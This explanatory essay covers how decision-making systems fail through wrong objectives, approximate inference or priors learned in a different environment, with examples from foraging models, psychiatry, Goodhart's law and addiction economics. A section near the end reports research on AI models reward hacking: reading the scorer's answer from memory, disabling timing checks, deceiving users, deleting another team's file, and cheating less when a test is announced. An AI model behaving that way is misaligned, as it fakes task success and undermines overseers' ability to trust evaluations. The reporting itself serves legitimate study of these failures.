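# Three ways a decision-making system can fail: the wrong objective, approximate inference, and priors learned from a bad environment

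## What a decision-maker has to compute, and the three places it can fail

A decision-making system is anything that chooses among several actions based on what it knows, such as a person weighing a job offer, an animal looking for food, or a program that trades shares. When such a system keeps choosing badly, the problem may be its goal, how it reasons from information to a choice, or the expectations it has formed from past experience. For example, three gamblers might lose their savings for different reasons. The first cares more about the thrill than the money. The second wants the money but estimates the odds with a rough rule, because calculating them would take too long. The third won heavily in her first week, so she reasonably came to expect that she would win, and she still expects it.

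Huys, Guitart-Masip, Dolan and Dayan drew this division in *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (2015) to classify the ways psychiatric disorders impair people's decisions. Their field, computational psychiatry, describes mental illness in terms of the calculations a brain has to carry out and how those calculations fail. Schulz and Dayan applied the division to machines in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (2020). They argued that no computer or brain can choose perfectly over the long run in a changing, partly known world, so machines will face similar trade-offs to brains and fail in similar ways. Both papers rest on Bayesian decision theory, and each of the three failures is a fault in a particular part of the calculation the theory prescribes.

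### The calculation behind a good choice

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. Its rule for learning goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Its modern form owes most to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who independently treated probabilities as degrees of belief between the world wars. On their view, a reasoner can assign a probability to an event that happens only once, such as a particular election or winter, even though it has no long-run frequency.

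A foraging animal illustrates all the parts. The numbers come from Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, whose full model also lets the seasons change while the animal forages. At each opportunity, the animal can take one of two *actions*, trying for food or resting. The world is in one of two *states*, a good season or a bad one. A state summarizes everything about the environment that matters for what will happen next. Trying succeeds with probability 0.8 in a good season and 0.2 in a bad one. The *objective*, or utility function, is the rule that scores outcomes, and the animal tries to make its score as high as possible. A success scores +1, a failure −1 for the wasted effort, and a rest 0.

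The forager cannot see which season it is in. Its *prior* is the probability it gives to each state before it has any evidence; if good and bad seasons come equally often, it should start at 0.5. The *likelihood* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a given state holds, so a success has a likelihood of 0.8 in a good season and 0.2 in a bad one. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into a *posterior*, the probability of the state once the evidence is in:

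P(good | success) = P(success | good) × P(good) / P(success)

With a prior of 0.5, this gives (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Working with odds is quicker. A success is four times as likely in a good season as in a bad one, so each success multiplies the odds of a good season by four, and each failure divides them by four.

The forager then has to turn its belief into a choice. The *expected utility* of an action is its average score, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and the theory's rule is to take the action for which this figure is highest. Let p be the forager's probability that the season is good. Its chance of success is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, and its chance of failure is what remains, 0.8 − 0.6p. So

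expected utility of trying = (0.2 + 0.6p) × 1 + (0.8 − 0.6p) × (−1) = 1.2p − 0.6

Each attempt is worth 0.6 to a forager certain that the season is good and −0.6 to one certain that it is bad. Resting is worth 0 in either season, so the forager should try when p is above 0.5 and rest when it is below 0.5.

That threshold applies to a one-shot chooser, which treats every opportunity as if it were the last. An animal with many opportunities ahead has another reason to try, because each attempt also gives it information about the season. Under the best long-run strategy that Trimmer and colleagues computed, the animal sometimes tries even when failure is more likely than success. The foragers below are all one-shot choosers, to keep the arithmetic short.

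A decision-maker has to do two computations. *Inference* combines a prior with evidence to produce a posterior, and *planning* uses the posterior and the objective to choose an action. Shortcuts can enter at either stage, and when sorting failures we count both stages as inference in a broad sense. Few people would claim that humans or animals do these calculations faithfully. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran many experiments in which people broke the theory's rules. Here we use the theory as a standard for identifying the right choice, so that we can ask which part of the calculation led away from it.

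### Wrong problem, wrong solution, wrong environment

Huys, Guitart-Masip, Dolan and Dayan (2015) trace bad decisions to the framing of a problem or task, to the cognitive mechanisms a person uses to solve it, or to the past data the environment has provided. Schulz and Dayan call these same classes the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment.

A system with the wrong objective is working on the wrong problem, and it will harm itself or others even if it calculates flawlessly and takes every complication into account. Schulz and Dayan's machine example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Their human example is a person set on avoiding catastrophe, who may be more cautious than other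 people think reasonable. The 2015 paper's word, "framing", is broader than "objective", since one can also frame a task badly by overlooking an available action. But Schulz and Dayan's examples all concern the objective, which is also the part we can isolate with the forager's arithmetic.

A system can reach the wrong solution because exact Bayesian calculation takes so much computation that every real system uses a simpler method instead. People who stop thinking early to save time and energy end up with beliefs biased in a predictable direction. Planning methods also take shortcuts. One simple method chooses actions using only a running estimate of how much reward each has produced, and a system that relies on it can go on repeating an action after it has seen that the action no longer produces reward. Looking ahead with an explicit model of the world avoids this mistake, but takes time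 and a lot of working memory.

The wrong environment category covers systems that evolution, a programmer or their own learning has fitted to one set of circumstances but that must now act in another. Schulz and Dayan describe an apparatus, built by the psychologist Wayne Hershberger in the 1980s, in which a cup of food retreated at twice the speed of any chick that walked towards it and approached any chick that walked away. Chicks have a built-in tendency to walk towards food, which would have fed them almost anywhere else. Schulz and Dayan's machine example is language software that often took one sentence to be the negation of another merely because it contained an extra word. The inference was sound in the training data because most of the negated sentences there contained the extra word "not".

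The same group divided the causes of a single illness in a similar but not identical way. Huys, Daw and Dayan (2015), in *Depression*, looked for the origin of depressive pessimism in how the brain evaluates its options, how it estimates the state of the world, and a miscalibration between person and environment that can sustain itself. Evaluation and state estimation both involve processing information, so a shortcut could make either go wrong. The miscalibration is the same failure as the wrong environment.

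### Three foragers that rest in a good season

Suppose the season is good and three foragers are all resting. An observer who knew the season would see all three making the same mistake.

The fearful forager knows that the season is good, but it scores a failure as −5 when the true score is −1. Trying is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the animal rests. No evidence could change its mind, because it is already certain of the most favourable state there is. Any forager that scores failure below −4 will rest for life. Too little pleasure in success has the same effect. If failure keeps its true score of −1 but a success feels worth less than 0.25, trying is not worthwhile even in the best season.

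The forgetful forager has the right objective, and its prior of 0.5 matches a region where good and bad seasons are equally common. It has tried four times, with three successes followed by a failure. The exact calculation starts from even odds, multiplies them by four for each success and divides them by four for the failure. This gives odds of 16 to 1, a posterior of 0.94, and a value for trying of about 0.53. The forager instead ignores the three successes and updates only on the latest outcome. One failure from even odds gives a posterior of 0.2, at which trying is worth −0.36, so it rests.

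The pessimistic forager scores outcomes correctly and would update correctly on anything it saw. It grew up where nine seasons in ten were bad, and accurately learned a prior of 0.1 for a good season. It has since moved to a place where nine seasons in ten are good. With its old prior, it values foraging at −0.48, so it never forages and never gets the successes that would correct its belief. One success would raise its belief in a good season only to 0.31, still too low for it to forage. A second would raise it to 0.64, and it would forage from then on.

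All three animals do the same thing, a problem that had worried researchers before the three classes had names. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, modelled two features of depression as different quantities in one calculation. They modelled anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in things once enjoyed, as a reduction in the effective size of rewards. They modelled helplessness as a prior belief that actions have unpredictable results, so that one good outcome is a poor sign of another. As they pointed out, either is a good reason not to act, and telling the two apart takes great care.

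### The replacement test

What separates the foragers is the repair that each would need. For any bad choice one can ask which component, if a correct one took its place and everything else stayed as it was, would restore the good choice. If the answer is the objective, the system was solving the wrong problem. If exact computation would do it, the system had the wrong solution, and if a prior suited to present circumstances would do it, the wrong environment. Applied to the three animals, the test gives these values for trying:

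| Forager | As it stands | With the true objective | With exact inference | With a prior that fits its present home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Forgetful | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.53 | −0.36 |
| Pessimistic | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.48 |

Each row has only one positive result. If a system has two faults, a single replacement may have no effect, and the tester has to look for the smallest set of replacements that works.

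The word "correct" matters because a second error can cancel the first. Suppose the pessimistic forager keeps its prior of 0.1 but feels a success as +3. It estimates its chance of success at 0.26, so trying is now worth 0.26 × 3 − 0.74, or 0.04, and it goes out to forage. In a good season its first attempt succeeds four times in five, and after two successes it believes strongly enough that the season is good to keep foraging at the true payoffs. Schulz and Dayan suggest this kind of treatment for systems that have become rigid because of a mismatch with their environment. Boosting the processing of reward may lead such a system to encounter the contrary evidence that frees it. This treatment works by changing the objective even though the fault was in the prior, so a remedy's success is weak evidence about what was broken.

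Which part of the system is at fault also depends on the task. If the pessimistic forager will face only one opportunity, only its prior is at fault. If it can expect about twenty opportunities in a season that does not change, an exact long-run planner with the same prior of 0.1 would make the first attempt, because the information gained could be worth more than the likely loss. The one-shot rule is then a shortcut that ignores the value of that information, and replacing either the rule or the prior would lead the forager to make the attempt. The test therefore identifies two faults, and there seems to be no principled reason to choose one over the other.

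"Prior" here has to cover the likelihood, meaning how probable each outcome is in a given season, as well as the probability of each season. A forager may be sure the season is good but have come to believe that even in a good season an attempt succeeds only four times in ten. It values an attempt at 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, the same value as the fearful forager gives it. Its objective is sound, but its likelihood is wrong. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015), in *The computational psychiatry of reward*, describe a person who thinks they are equally likely to be worthy or worthless, and believes that worthless people get rejected and worthy people get appreciated. When their paper is rejected, they conclude "I am worthless". Their starting belief was even-handed and their reasoning was valid, but the rule connecting the state of the world to the evidence was wrong. Moutoussis and colleagues treat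 such rules as a separate component. In the threefold division, they belong with the wrong environment whenever the person learned them from an unrepresentative past, as the helpless person of the 2008 model may have done.

Some bad results involve no fault. Suppose a forager starts with a belief of 0.5 that the season is good, tries once in a good season and fails, as one in five such animals will. It correctly lowers its belief to 0.2 and correctly rests. *Depression and anxiety* describes how the unlucky animals never discover that they were merely unlucky, because the prudent response to failure is to stop. If we apply the replacement test from the start of the season, we find nothing to replace. But the animal's posterior after the failure becomes its prior the next morning. If we start the analysis then, the animal has a prior of 0.2 from an unrepresentative experience, which looks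 like a small case of the wrong environment. Whether we classify the result as bad luck or a bad history therefore depends on when the analysis starts.

The test needs a standard of correctness for each component, and the standards differ in kind. Inference is correct if it follows Bayes' rule, while the prior is correct if it matches how often each state occurs in the situations the system now faces. If the pessimistic forager had stayed in its native region, its prior of 0.1 would be correct. It would still sit idle in the occasional good season, but its policy would be sound, because an animal that always tried there would lose 0.48 per attempt on average. *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness* (Huys, Browning and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that an imbalance in how people learn from good and bad outcomes can be a feature or a problem, depending on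 their goals and on the statistics of rewards and losses around them.

The theory provides no standard for judging the objective. The scores are inputs, and the theory only determines what follows from them. If a failed attempt exposes the animal to injury and really does leave it five units worse off, the fearful forager is right to stay at home. We can call its −5 an error only if we have already measured how much harm a failure does, or decided whose purposes the animal's choices should serve.

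## Pursuing the wrong objective

A system has the wrong objective when its beliefs and calculations are sound but the quantity it maximises is not the one that matters, as with the fearful forager. Better information or more time to think doesn't fix this, and can make the outcome worse because the system gets better at maximising the wrong quantity.

An objective can go wrong because someone left out a thing they value, because the system maximises a *proxy* (a measurable stand-in for the real goal), or because something corrupts the signal that reports the score. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, made no exception for food, and starved. University rankings use selectivity as a proxy for quality, and some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. A robot can corrupt its reward signal by tampering with the sensor or memory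 that records it, so that a high score no longer depends on anything the robot has achieved.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking, which they define as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor results on the true objective. Here the proxy is the corrupted signal. Omission fits the same pattern, since leaving something out of the objective gives it a weight of zero. The three routes therefore have the same mathematical form but need different repairs: adding the missing term, finding a better measure, or protecting the signal.

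### Why harder optimisation can hurt

Suppose a delivery firm divides ten units of effort between speed and safety, and the true value of the result is √speed + √safety, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The firm's planning software counts only speed.

The software starts with two units of effort on speed, two on safety and six unspent, for a true value of 2.83. It puts the six spare units into speed, and the true value rises to 4.24. It can then raise speed only by taking effort from safety. At first, moving a little effort this way loses twice as much true value as it gains, and the ratio gets worse as safety shrinks. When all ten units are on speed, the true value has dropped to 3.16. The best split, five units each, would have been worth 4.47.

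The proxy rose throughout, from 2 to 8 to 10. Anyone who checked it against the true value during the first stage would have concluded that speed was an excellent measure. A weaker optimiser that stopped at eight units would have served the firm better than one that continued. Skalse and colleagues point to similar real training runs, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses.

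This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The delivery firm illustrates the extremal one, where a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails far outside it. In the causal version, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal, just as turning a barometer's needle to "fair" doesn't change the weather. In the adversarial version, other people learn what the measure is and game it.

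The remaining mechanism, regression, is milder. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. Candidates who score 20 points above the mean are then, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. Hiring the top scorer is still the right policy, though the employer should expect some disappointment. Optimising an imperfect proxy harder is therefore harmful only when another factor is present, such as the trade-off between speed and safety.

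### How bad an incomplete objective can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy towards the highest value the limits allow.

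If the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster. The delivery firm ended at 3.16, still above the 2.83 it started with, because safety cannot fall below zero and losing all of it reduces value by only a finite amount in that example. Under the main theorem, however, the robot is certain to end at or below any given level of value, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when attributes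 contribute separately to value and to resource use, each uses resources at some minimum rate, and the value gained per unit of resource approaches zero as an attribute grows.

If natural logarithms replace the firm's square roots, the split with eight units on speed and two on safety is worth 2.77. A split that leaves only 0.01 units for safety is worth −2.30, and the value falls without limit as the amount spent on safety approaches zero.

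The theorem holds for any optimisation method that brings the proxy to its highest possible value, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for remedies in how the problem is set up. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. The delivery software would then have stopped at 4.24, but the list of things to hold constant is long and mostly unknown. The person could also keep revising the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not obstruct the revisions. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case guarantee.

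Economists have long studied the same gap in contracts between people, which never cover every eventuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares misspecified rewards to these contracts and treats misspecification as a fundamental problem rather than a result of bad engineering. Human employees cope with a vague contract partly because they weigh the consequences of doing things their community considers wrong. A robot with only a reward function has no equivalent way to fill the gaps.

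### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might hope to find a simplified objective, or proxy, that can never mislead. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

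The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe in this sense, because it never reverses the true ranking of two choices of rooms, although two choices can tie on one scale and differ on the other. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning the attic a higher score than cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth twice as much. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value between rooms depends on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting them equally is unsafe, because the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, get a higher score than the kitchen alone.

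Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and never cleans the kitchen scores 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 1.4 on the true reward but only 0.4 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result for every environment of the kind they studied. Once all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

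The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other, and the full set of policies allows that change. Such changes remain possible even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Restricting the system to a finite list of policies can rule them out, and for any such list that contains real differences in behaviour, a safe, informative proxy always exists.

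The definition is strict, so a proxy can be hackable without being hacked in practice. It counts even behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which the robot is unlikely to learn to do. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) ties the definition to actual harm. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the baseline's. Whether a result counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the choice of baseline. The delivery firm's final 3.16 is above its starting point of 2.83 but below its value halfway through.

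### Addiction and anxiety

Addictive drugs are the standard human example of a corrupted signal. As Schulz and Dayan put it, very many of them appear to hijack the mechanisms by which the brain reports reward. David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into a model. It starts from the theory that the brain chemical dopamine carries a *prediction error*, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which drives learning:

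new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

If food is worth 1, the prediction error is large at first and shrinks to zero as the learned value approaches 1. Redish proposed that a drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicts it, so the error never falls below some positive amount. If that amount is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.05 to the learned value, which therefore grows without limit. The learning rule works correctly, but the error signal it receives is false. Redish's model accounts for how drug use becomes less sensitive to costs over time.

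The model also makes a testable prediction about blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a tone fully predicts food learns little about a light later added to the tone, because no error remains to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, blocking should fail. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) paired a tone with self-administered cocaine in one group of rats, then added a light. A second group had the tone and light together from the start. Only the second group later pressed a lever to turn on the light, so blocking had occurred. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) offered rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. This is hard to reconcile with a learned value that rises with every dose.

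Redish had by then moved to a broader account. *A Unified Framework for Addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) lists ten vulnerabilities in the decision process. They include false reward signals and overvaluation by the habit system, but also misclassifying one's situation and discounting the future too fast. The corrupted signal is still one of several possible causes of addiction, and some of the others are faults of inference.

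Anxiety is a less clear case of a wrong objective because the dread of catastrophe that Schulz and Dayan describe can concern "either the chance or consequence" of disaster. The objective is wrong only if a person gives too much weight to the consequence, since overestimating the chance is a mistaken belief.

Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, Prudence and Planning as Risk, Avoidance and Worry*, modelled anxious caution with conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that scores an action by the average of its worst outcomes. For example, a forager might know that the season is good and that four in five attempts succeed. If it considers only the worst 30% of outcomes, it counts all the failures (20%) and only some of the successes (10%). With a success worth 1 and a failure worth −1, the average is (−0.2 + 0.1) / 0.3, or −0.33, so it rests. A forager that averaged over all outcomes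 but believed that two in three attempts fail would get the same number, so giving bad outcomes too much weight can have the same effect as overestimating their probability.

Experimental evidence does not favour the simplest version, in which losses hurt anxious people more. Charpentier and colleagues (2017) offered gambles to unmedicated people with anxiety disorders and to healthy volunteers. The anxious group avoided risk more but was no more averse to losses. However, the gambles involved only small sums of money, so the test may have missed a distortion that applies only to catastrophic outcomes.

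### Reward hacking in AI models

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a higher score more likely. On a coding task, the score may come from running tests, which a model can sometimes pass without writing working code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often OpenAI's o3 did this.

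On HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR thought this was most likely because RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the timing check.

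Such behaviour counts as a wrong objective only if the model understood what it was supposed to do. When METR asked o3 whether its plan on that task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and most runs still contained a plan to hack. Even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with consequential research, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. But on some tasks o3 reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted, and on one it acted on a false belief, looking for an answer file that did not exist. METR's human testers were paid for high scores and so had a reason to cheat, but they produced only one known hack of this kind.

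The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test records in November 2025 and found that successful cheating was rare. On 498 real software bugs, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests for five without genuinely fixing the bug, and the other models in that comparison never did. Attempts were much more common. On 40 hacking puzzles, each of 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and no guess worked. The number of successful cheats therefore depends on how hard the scorer is to fool as well as on the model's tendency to cheat.

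Reward hacking rates reported in 2026 vary widely with the design of the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model hacked 37.5% of the time on coding problems with no legitimate solution. Telling it not to cheat lowered the rate to 20%, whereas the same kind of instruction did not help with o3.

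AI agents seem to cheat more on long tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an account of METR's 2026 risk report, states that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

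OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests that METR (2026) considered none of its estimates of the model's ability robust. METR was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when runs with cheating were left out.

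By December 2026 some models were cheating very little on such tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a page from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer, and includes a case where an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

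A model may cheat less because it has a better objective or because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But it supports METR's worry, raised in June, that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour might mean models had learned to evade detection. Penalising every hack that a monitor catches also rewards the hacks it misses, so METR suggested using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and closing them. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training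 becomes harder as models advance. Whether models trained on hackable tasks go on to other kinds of misconduct is a question about how the three failures interact.

### Wrong by whose standard?

All these measurements are based on what the person who set the task wanted. By this standard, an AI model has the wrong objective if it pursues something its designer did not intend. That works well enough for a coding test, but designers can want the wrong thing too. A video service may rank its clips by advertising revenue alone. If revenue is all the company wants, the software has the correct objective by this standard, even if the ranking harms viewers.

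Natural selection offers a standard that nobody had to choose. Moutoussis and colleagues describe reward as a good surrogate for longer-term biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. On this view, our appetites are proxies for those goals. Sweetness, for example, once marked nourishing food. Yet few people would accept survival and reproduction as the final measure of their own choices. By that measure, a couple who use contraception because they want no children are making a mistake, and so is a person who gives up their life for a stranger.

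An observer who tries to infer the standard from behaviour faces a different problem because, as Moutoussis and colleagues note, any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some set of costs and rewards. A person who stays in bed all day may be maximising the value of staying in bed. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming what people ought to want. For example, they assume that two lumps of sugar are better than one for a hungry person, and measure how hard the person works for them. The assumption becomes shaky if the hungry person is overweight and wants to be slim, and shakier still if that wish comes from social pressure.

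That leaves the person's own judgement on reflection. An addict who wishes they wanted something else seems to have the wrong objective by this standard, without any outsider imposing one. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addiction need not involve a mistake of any kind. Their premises are these:

- Enjoyment today depends on current use of the drug, on other goods, and on a stock of past use, which builds up with each dose and decays over time.
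- A larger stock lowers enjoyment, through damage to health and through tolerance.
- A larger stock also makes the next dose more valuable relative to abstaining.
- The person has stable preferences, foresees all these effects, and maximises enjoyment over a lifetime, discounting the future at a constant rate.

Becker and Murphy define addiction as past use raising present use, which happens when the third effect is strong enough compared with the harm the person foresees. Their model can have two stable states, abstinence and heavy use, with a tipping point between them. A divorce or job loss can push someone past the tipping point, and someone with a strong addiction may be able to quit only by stopping abruptly. In this model, addicts may well be unhappy, but preventing them from using the drug would make them even unhappier.

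The theory predicts that smokers will cut down when they expect higher prices later, since smoking now makes later smoking more valuable. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found support for this in US cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cuts consumption by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. But Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard statistical test to other goods and found that milk looked addictive too, so a positive result is weak evidence for the theory.

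Gruber and Kőszegi (2001) made a more damaging reply, which challenged the constant discount rate. They confirmed that smoking falls when governments announce future tax rises, but showed that people with a self-control problem would respond in the same way. Suppose a dose brings 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of harm a year later. A rational addict who multiplies value by 0.8 for each year of delay takes the dose, because the harm counts as only 9.6, and would have planned to take it a year earlier. Someone who multiplies all future value by 0.8, however distant, also looks ahead and takes the dose today. But a year earlier, this person would have weighed 8 units of pleasure against 9.6 of harm and planned to abstain, so taking the dose breaks their own plan.

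Other economists challenged the remaining assumptions. Orphanides and Zervos (1995) dropped perfect foresight. In their model, people do not know how easily they will become addicted, learn by experimenting, and may regret the result. The fault then lies in their initial beliefs, which bears on whether the three classes of failure are distinct. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) denied that people always take a drug because they prefer to. They proposed that environmental cues can put people into a "hot" state in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences, so their choices in that state do not reveal their objective.

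These replies show only that some addicts fail by their own standards. Others may be rational and care little about the future. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that we have no rigorous account of how much a person *should* discount the future, so the statistical link between steep discounting and addiction cannot by itself show that addicts discount wrongly. They conclude that the line between eccentric reasoning and disorder is often a matter of cultural judgement.

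They take seriously the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that diagnosis often turns deviance into illness and overrides people's freedom. They place themselves in the same libertarian tradition but reject its extreme form because it dismisses real suffering. They propose that the clinician assess what may have gone wrong, in the patient's utilities or elsewhere, and decide with the patient what to change. This approach makes the patient's own life goals the main standard, and it requires that the patient can weigh the issues. They acknowledge that acute psychosis may severely impair this ability.

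## Why exact inference is out of reach and what replaces it

The forager's calculation was short because its world had only two states. Realistic problems have far more, and the exact calculation soon becomes too large for any brain or computer.

### How fast the problem grows

Suppose a doctor considers thirty conditions, each of which a patient may or may not have. There are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion, and each extra condition doubles that number. To find the probability of one condition by brute force, the doctor has to weight every combination by its prior and likelihood, then add up the weights of those that include the condition.

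Writing the problem down is much easier. A *Bayesian network* lists the direct influences on each variable (its "parents") and gives the variable's probabilities for every setting of those parents. If all thirty variables are yes-or-no and none has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough. Multiplying one probability per variable gives the probability of any complete combination of values, but computing a posterior may still require summing over a huge number of combinations.

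The number of branches in a plan also grows exponentially. With two options at each step, a plan of d steps has 2^d branches, so planning thirty steps ahead again means considering about a billion. If each option can also have two outcomes, there are that many branches after fifteen steps.

Some large problems can be reduced to small ones. A forager that tries thirty times could see any of about a billion sequences of successes and failures. But if the season doesn't change, its belief depends only on the number of successes, so it has 31 cases to distinguish. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method can find such a reduction for every large problem.

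### The complexity results

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way of finding one that is much faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe no fast methods exist,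 and that even a proof that they do exist might not supply one quick enough to use.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Kwisthout (2016) uses the formula "neither A nor B, and not C" in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A network can represent A, B and C as fair coin flips and add variables whose values follow from them by logic. The probability that the whole formula is true then equals the share of combinations that satisfy it, here one in eight. With a hundred coin flips there would be too many combinations to list, but an exact inference method would still return the probability. A probability above zero would show that the formula can be true, and deciding whether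 a formula can be true is a standard NP-hard problem.

The same figure also gives the number of solutions, and researchers believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. In November 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic version of this belief. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that is as hard to compute as the number of solutions. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that we still do not know whether ordinary algorithms, which can do more than add and multiply, could count solutions quickly.

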